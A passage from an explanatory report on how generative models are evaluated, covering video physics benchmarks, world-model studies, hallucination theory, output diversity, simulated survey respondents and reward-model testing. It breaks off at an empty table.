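Here *v* compares the generated video with the real one, *r* compares the two real performances, MSE is the squared pixel difference, and *M* runs over the three overlap measures. If the generated video scores 0.3 on an overlap measure and the two real performances score 0.6, the model gets half the credit for that measure. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the real one as a repeat of the experiment would be.

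Rädsch and colleagues corrected the benchmark because they found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They then tested six models, four times each. All scores below use the corrected videos and scoring.

| Model | Score with the original instructions | Score with improved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
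| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

These scores depend on more than how well the models follow physical laws. Much of the improvement in Sora 2's score came from instructions that kept the camera still, though a moving camera breaks no physical law. Scores under the same model name can also change greatly over time. With the original instructions, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. A generated video can also lose marks for showing a physically possible outcome that differs from the filmed one.

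*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not need a matching real video. It uses specialised vision models to estimate quantities such as an object's size, position and speed, and checks whether they obey the relevant law. Of its 25 physical measures, 17 are purely numerical, and a language model that can interpret video judges all or part of the other eight. In October 2026, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for following written prompts but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. The researchers hand-picked the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so 30.0 is not a percentage of correct videos. It corresponds to about 2.2 on their original scale of 1 to 5.

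### Which failures have shrunk

Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* has the longest record of comparable scores. In February 2025, the best score on its leaderboard from a single starting frame was 22.8%, and Sora scored 10.0%. Magi-1 reached 30.2% two months later. In June 2026, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reported 43.8%, or 48.9% for the best of several attempts. For models that start from a clip, the best score rose from 29.5% to 56.0% and then 59.7% over the same period. The developers' figures are probably a best case. With the original scoring and improved instructions, Rädsch and colleagues measured only 27.8% for Cosmos3-Nano, a version with 16 billion parameters, although a different model size or different prompts could account for some of the gap.

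Video models have improved much faster at following prompts than at obeying physics. On PVBench, Wan 2.1 scored 64.8 for following prompts and Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2. For mechanics and conservation laws, Wan 2.1 scored 24.8 and Seedance 2.5 scored 30.0. Wan 2.2 followed prompts better than Wan 2.1 but scored lower on mechanics, at 20.5. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which generates detailed questions about each video, also found lower scores for physics than for showing the right objects and actions. Veo 3 scored 0.98 for objects, 0.78 for actions and 0.68 for physics.

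Six-fingered hands and garbled signs were common in generated still images in 2022 but are now unusual in the output of the leading generators. This fits the idea that faulty hands come from the gaps between groups, because models filled those gaps less when they had more training data. Measuring how far the failure rate has fallen would require running the same check on old and new models with the same requests, including hands holding things and signs with long texts. The 31% for hands in 2024 can't serve as the starting point, because it came from a small model trained on only 5,000 photographs. Counting needs a test at each number, since a model that reliably draws three apples may still fail at eleven.

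These results mostly support Grace's expectation that gaps close as models and data grow, though some gaps close much faster than others. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models reproduce regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, but that nothing in the models enforces physical laws.

### Recovering a street map from taxi rides

A model that generates sequences can also follow the rules at almost every step and still have the overall structure wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

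Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models never received the map, but they predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route. The researchers then tested whether the models allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. The models often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the models' directions, it contained streets at impossible angles and streets that passed over others. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours.

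Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the model trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from it with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network also represented the streets, they inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the network a turn to take, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%. This is strong evidence that the network has a mostly faithful map.

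Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model fails because it misidentifies the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. Far into a ride and far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When they strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely.

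In that test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. If every ride had lasted the maximum of 99 turns, that would be about one illegal turn in 1,100, which is why a test of single turns makes the model look nearly perfect. In the detour test, the researchers replaced three quarters of the model's choices with its least likely legal turn, and 25.6% of rides included an illegal turn.

Beckmann and colleagues also weaken the evidence from equivalent routes. In all 146 pairs they examined, the network located the taxi at the correct intersection after both routes, even though 94 of those pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away and left the routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, so the test partly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. The model still produces invalid routes, but the diagnosis affects how a developer might fix it. More training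 rides through the rare situations might fix a model that has a map but gets lost, while a model without a map would need to learn much more.

### Whether an orbit model has learned gravity

A model can also predict its data accurately without having learned the law that produced them. Kepler's laws predict where planets will be, but Newton's also give the force on each planet and apply to problems that Kepler's can't solve. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on simulated orbits had learned Newton's laws. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even for solar systems it had not been trained on.

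Their test assumes that what a model has learned affects how it generalises from a few new examples. They continue training a trained model on a small artificial dataset that obeys the proposed law, record its answers to new questions, and repeat this with many such datasets. For a board game, a model that has learned the rules should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually give different answers for different positions. The second condition is needed because a model that always gave the same answer would meet the first.

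The researchers trained the orbit model further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. They then searched for a formula that fitted its poor predictions and got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the set of solar systems they used. In the board game Othello, the models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar internal signals.

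The orbit result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law. It isn't evidence that the model left out anything in its training data, which contained positions but no forces. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants new orbits, but anyone who hopes to use a few examples to adapt the model to calculate the force on a spacecraft should run a test like this first.

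## Testing language models against human text and facts

A language model may lack rare facts, which a tester can check by asking questions with known answers. It may also give nearly the same answer every time to a question that people would answer in many different ways. To detect this, a tester has to collect many of the model's answers to one question and compare them with answers from many people.

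### Why facts seen only once lead to errors

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model trained well on text will produce some hallucinations even if the text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which cannot be worked out from other facts.

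It begins with a way to estimate how much the training data lack, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that fact *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all statements of its kind, and that the training data contain *N* such statements. On average,

$$\frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1} \approx \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The last sum is the share of new statements that will be about facts absent from the training data, because (1−*p*)^*N* is the chance that a fact never appeared there. Counting the facts seen once is therefore a way to estimate how often unseen facts will come up.

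Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of new birthday statements will then be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it makes with a given probability are about that common in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training text. It will get nearly all of those dates wrong, so its error rate will be about 20%.

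That figure is a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements are about a million well-known people, 95% of the people in the data appear only once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

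Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples, the minimum falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20% or less, so the lower bound is close to exact when there are many examples. These rates apply when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Someone who asks only about obscure people would see far more errors.

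The theorem assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, that the training text is free of errors, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise the error rate. The argument doesn't cover arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer, or facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Something else must therefore cause models to invent articles, perhaps the limited size of the network.

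Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only learned to predict text, because training would tend to scale the model's higher probabilities up or down if that lowered its loss. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the theory experimentally and found the predicted link between once-seen facts, calibration and errors, but the strength of the link varied considerably with the model and the data. The 20% in the example is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

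A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of known answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. But a model that abstains still lacks the missing fact, such as a person's birthday. Looking the fact up in a database when asked lets the model answer correctly, if the database contains it. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

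Many tests discourage models from abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. At 90% confidence, the expected gain and the expected loss are then both 0.9 points.

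### How much current models know about rare subjects

Before these theorems, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured the effect of rarity directly. It counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the link was causal. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Giving models relevant documents to read reduced their dependence on the training text.

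Models have improved greatly since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, contains difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

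Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. Together with its net score, that implies about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones, with the rest unanswered or partly right. Gemini was therefore much safer to rely on, although it gave fewer correct answers.

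Accuracy is more useful than the net score for judging completeness, but it misses some questions that a model could have answered when it abstained. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, another test of short factual questions, has included an instruction not to abstain since August 2026. This gives a fairer count of known facts, though it also includes some lucky guesses.

Web search reduces language models' hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of older models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Web search cut the share of hallucinated answers from Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, it cut the rate of citation errors, such as references to sources that don't exist, from 38.6% to 7%. However, 29.5% of answers still made claims that the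 cited source did not support.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two of these were reversed, such as asking which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

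Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. When reasoning models worked through the question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

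A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four, which widens the gap between storage and recall. This can't explain the gap between popular and rare facts, because the tests were the same for both. The more serious limit is that every fact came from Wikipedia. Facts on a little-visited Wikipedia page are still far better known than a birthday in a single local obituary, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to facts that appear only once on the web.

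A tester can use this method for any rare fact. If the model completes the original passage correctly but fails the plain question, the fact is stored in the network, and better prompts or reasoning may help the model produce it. If it fails both, the model probably needs more data or a search tool.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews work on several kinds of rare knowledge besides obscure names: minor languages and dialects, the culture of regions with little online presence, specialist knowledge, and facts that are very recent or long forgotten. In one study it describes, openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt listed the relevant signs.

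Badhe and colleagues describe causes of missing knowledge besides rarity in the training text and sampling cut-offs. Programs that split text into tokens break rare names into many pieces, which makes them harder to learn. Later training on human preferences can teach a model to give safe, generic replies to obscure questions. Badhe and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by frequency and subject instead of relying on an average. They also warn that no definition of rarity is settled. For example, a fact that is rare on the web may be basic knowledge in materials science.

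### Sameness within and across models

A question such as "What is a good metaphor for time?" has no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and studied 100 of them. They drew 50 answers to each of these requests from each of 25 models and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and two models sometimes wrote the same motto word for word.

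Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs for the same request exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The sameness is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

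The content of the answers is easier to judge than their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. The comparison was to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original set. They objected to the original description of two groups of answers, rivers and weavers, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers and the rest were many rare metaphors. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

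Neither study compared the models with people. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a high share of river metaphors might match human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect human answers but suspected that most came from language models. A tester who needs a human baseline could use answers to exam or essay questions that people wrote before chatbots were common.

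The number of answers also limits what such a test can show. By the formula for rare features, if a particular idea is missing from 50 of a model's answers, that is significant evidence that the model underproduces the idea only if at least 6% of people would give it. Both studies therefore show how dominant the most common answer is but provide little evidence about whether a model can produce an unusual one.

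### Variety before and after later training

Developers train a base model to predict text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, often train it to favour answers that people or other models prefer, and may use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass automatic checks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers were after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every version. They drew 16 answers per request on 15 tasks, such as summaries, stories and mathematics, and averaged the distances between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the results as a share of the base model's variety, with changes in percentage points.

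| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained only with automatic rewards | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The example answers used in fine-tuning reduced variety more than preference training did, although preference training is often blamed for uniform answers. The examples for Think came from only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on examples from more varied sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. Turning off Think's reasoning restored none of it, so the narrowing was in the network and not in the style of answering. The study covers only 7-billion-parameter models from one family, but it is good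 evidence that the choice of training examples matters as much as the training method.

Some of the lost variety had no value, because a base model's answers differ partly in the mistakes they make. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on requests with strict formatting rules. For stories, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet a language model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

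On stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would have missed this loss of variety in meaning, so a tester should count different ideas.

### Temperature and hidden variety

Users often try to get more varied answers by raising the temperature, a sampling setting *T* that changes each token's probability *p*ᵢ to

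$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of *T* = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. If a model gives "river" a probability of 90%, "thief" 9% and "glacier" 1%, these become 99%, 1% and 0.01% at *T* = 0.5, and 70%, 22% and 7% at *T* = 2.

A high temperature makes every improbable token more likely, including unsuitable ones. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in a billion, together they would make up one in 20,000 draws at *T* = 1 but 54% of draws at *T* = 2, and the text would be gibberish. Cut-offs such as top-*k* prevent this but may also remove the rare answer the user wanted. Temperature also only rescales the probabilities the network gives, so if later training has pushed an idea's probability close to zero, no useful temperature will restore it to its original rate.

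Rewording the prompt can work better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, such as casting the model as a poet known for startling images, on 12 topics. All five spread the answers out more in the embedding. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

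Sometimes a model can describe variety that it doesn't produce. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) examines which destinations air travellers choose when leaving one airport. When asked repeatedly to name one destination, Llama 3.3 70B gave answers concentrated on very few airports, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. When asked for the probability of each destination, it gave a broad distribution in a single reply. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

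These findings suggest how to tell whether a model never learned a feature or learned it but had it hidden by later training. Suppose a chatbot never expresses a political view held by 10% of people. A tester can ask it to state the view and estimate what share of people hold it. If the statement is convincing and the estimate is near 10%, the model has learned something about the view. A correct percentage alone is weaker evidence, since the model may only have memorised a published poll.

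If the developer has released the base model, the tester can also compare the probabilities that the base model and the chatbot give to real people's statements of the view. If the base model gives these statements about the same probability as similar statements of common views, but the chatbot gives them far less, later training has suppressed the view. If both give them unusually low probability, the base model probably never learned the view well. This comparison is often impossible with commercial models because most companies reveal only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

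### Simulated survey respondents

Loss of variety matters most when a model stands in for a population. In silicon sampling, researchers describe a person's age, sex, politics and other traits to a language model and have it answer a survey as that person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of opinion from a long-running survey of American voters. In later work, researchers gave a model two-hour interviews with real people. The model then predicted those people's answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked the same questions again.

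A model can match a group's average opinion without matching its range of opinions. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, which covers moral and political attitudes. The simulated answers were less spread out on every question, and their standard deviation averaged 23% to 24% of the real one. The closest match was on homosexuality in Singapore, where the simulated answers kept 66% to 70% of the spread. The researchers suggest that the models treated it as the country's one live moral dispute. If so, a model may reproduce disagreement mainly where people have written about the disagreement itself.

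Models can omit minority answers altogether. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked a model 193 questions, prompting it to answer as members of various groups. It always gave the same answer to 17 questions as a liberal and to 9 as a woman. A model fine-tuned on text from those groups did so for 6 questions as a liberal and none as a woman. Such losses affect many surveys because opinion is often divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question and country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a widely used collection of international polls.

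Another loss shows only when a tester looks at how each respondent's answers fit together. Suppose 60% of the people who want lower taxes also want less immigration. A simulated population could have the right share for each opinion, but 95% of those who want lower taxes could also want less immigration, leaving very few people with mixed views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes several studies that found this excessive consistency, one of them in simulated philosophers.

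*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how well people simulated by language models covered the combinations of answers that real people gave in two surveys. No model covered them as well as a second set of real people would. With the main settings, every model did worse than a program that drew each answer at its real rate, independently of the person's other answers. Correcting the models' answer rates made them better than this program but not better than a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method that keeps the real rates and the correlations between pairs of questions. The usual scores for single questions did not reveal the failure.

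The comparison is demanding for language models, because the statistical programs start from real survey answers, which a language model might not have. It still shows that a researcher who already has the survey data gains little by replacing a copula with simulated people. A language model could be worth using for a question that nobody has asked, but the researcher can't check its answers without asking people.

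*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers shift with the order and labels of the options. Shuffling the options can make the answers look more varied without bringing them closer to public opinion, so a wider spread is not necessarily an improvement.

Before using simulated respondents, a researcher can test them against an existing survey. The researcher splits the real respondents into two random halves and measures how much the halves differ in the average, spread and minority share for each question, and in the correlations between questions. The simulated population should differ from either half by little more than that. The researcher has to run the test separately for each group that matters, since a model can match the whole country while giving every member of a small religious community the same opinion.

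## Testing models of human preference

People can't read every reply a chatbot writes during training, so developers need a model that scores answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a quality that people care about doesn't affect the score, this stage of training doesn't encourage it.

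A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a single score. A complete one would adjust that score by about the right amount for every quality that matters to people.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the predicted chance that a person chooses *a* is

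$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1.2 and 0.2 to two answers about fixing a leaking tap. From this gap of 1, the formula predicts that people choose the first answer 73% of the time. The training penalty works like a language model's loss. It is 0.31 nats when a person chooses the first answer and 1.31 when they choose the second. If 70 of 100 people choose the first answer, the average penalty is 0.613. Training then narrows the gap to ln(70/30), or 0.85, which makes the predicted share 70% and lowers the penalty to its minimum of 0.611, the same as in the tea and coffee example.

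Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same choices equally well, so comparisons alone don't show whether both answers are good or both are useless.

If everyone valued the answers identically and their choices varied only as the formula predicts, enough comparisons would reveal how much more people value one answer than another. A tester can check whether real choices fit these assumptions. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 84% prefer A to C.

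When people value answers differently, a weaker guarantee holds in some cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat an answer's value to one person as its average value plus a random departure. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, the fitted scores rank answers by average value if the departures are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The guarantee doesn't apply when some answers divide people much more than others.

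### Length, style and other confounded features

A comparison records which answer a person chose but not why. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, a score that counts facts and a score that counts words fit the choices equally well, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two scores.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that such confounding is common. Raters tend to choose longer answers and answers that agree with their own beliefs, and RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. Correcting for length is difficult because people sometimes want a longer answer. In one study the paper cites, two corrections weakened the link between length and score but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where raters favoured the longer answer.

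Testers can look for confounded features without guessing them in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embeddings of the two answers in each pair and trained a small network to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. Across seven datasets, predicting preferences from the features gave about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. The table gives some of the results.

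| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic | Helps with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Community Alignment, a survey in five countries | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
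| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

These are correlations, and some would mislead a developer who took them at face value. The negative result for sustainability may not mean that the raters disliked the topic, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic, even when it is relevant.

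A reward model trained on the LMArena comparisons chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a widely used test, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of the refusal pattern, its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2% without lowering its other scores. The model had learned from the data to prefer unsafe answers, and testing it on more held-out data from the same website would not have exposed this.

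### What the newest benchmark scores show

RM-Bench, another test of reward models, tries to separate style from substance. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five models ranked correctly in a comparison from *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Guessing would give 50%.

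| Skywork reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, version 0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, version 2 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, version 2 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version 2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version 2, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The oldest of these models did worse than guessing when style and substance conflicted, but the newest was right more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that better data and training can largely remove a known confound.

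Length may still have some influence on scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 between length and score for two reward models on RewardBench 2. Some of that correlation could be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. A length correction fitted on other data raised the 0.37 correlation to 0.44.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models scored about 20 points lower on its benchmark than on the original RewardBench. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported scores of 85.0% for a language model that followed a written procedure for judging answers and 84.1% for the best ordinary reward model in its comparison.

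A model's average score can hide a weak area. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reported that a leading Skywork model scored 96.7% on safety but 64.1% on following precise instructions. Its developers had trained it on a special set of safety comparisons.

Surface features may also partly predict the benchmark's own labels. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such patterns in RewardBench 2. In the subset on staying focused on a request, nine of the ten strongest predictors were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the safety subset, the wording of apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared. A model could gain some of its safety score by favouring such refusals, so testers should include harmless requests where refusing is wrong.

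Some social biases are almost unrelated to benchmark scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. Those scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of gender bias. Leading models tended to give higher scores to answers that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but to answers that repeated stereotypes about gender and occupation. These biases partly cancelled, so a model's average bias could be close to zero even if it was biased in every category.

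The wording of the test also affected the results. One leading model ranked only 39% of a set of common-sense moral pairs correctly, but 99.6% when given an explicit instruction. A tester should try several wordings before concluding that a reward model lacks a moral concept.

### When raters disagree

A reward model is usually trained on the choices of many people without any record of who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to US universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families, while a minority depends on that information.

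Suppose 70% of users are well off and value an answer about application essays at 1.0 and an answer about the grant at 0.9. The other 30% value the essay answer at 0 and the grant answer at 1.0. The essay answer's average value is 0.70, and the grant answer's is 0.93. Yet the essay answer wins 70% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.85 higher. A chatbot trained to maximise that score would give everyone the essay answer.

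The comparisons can't reveal this mistake because they record only the direction of each preference. If the low-income students valued the essay answer at 0.9 instead of 0, they would make the same choices, but the essay answer would have an average value of 0.97 and be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

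They also prove that the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are available. Suppose the developer adds two poor answers, a vague list of grants and an out-of-date one. The well-off students rank the essay answer first, then the grant answer, the vague list and the out-of-date list. The low-income students rank the grant answer first, then the two lists, with the essay answer last. The essay answer still wins 70% of its comparisons. The grant answer wins 30% against the essay answer and 100% against each list, an average of 77%, so it now has the higher score even though no student has changed their preference between the two.

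### Finding minority preferences

A 70/30 split can mean that 30% of people consistently want something different, or that everyone leans the same way but chooses inconsistently. The Bradley–Terry fit is identical in both cases. A tester can distinguish them by recording who made each choice and asking each person about several similar pairs. If everyone chose the majority option with a 70% chance each time, two choices by the same person would match 58% of the time. If 30% of people consistently wanted something different, the two choices would always match.

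Real raters fall between these extremes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's judgements varied within a theme in a dataset about harmful content. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, so there was no separate group of bad raters that a developer could remove.

A reward model can also estimate the disagreement itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

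| Training labels and scoring rule | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
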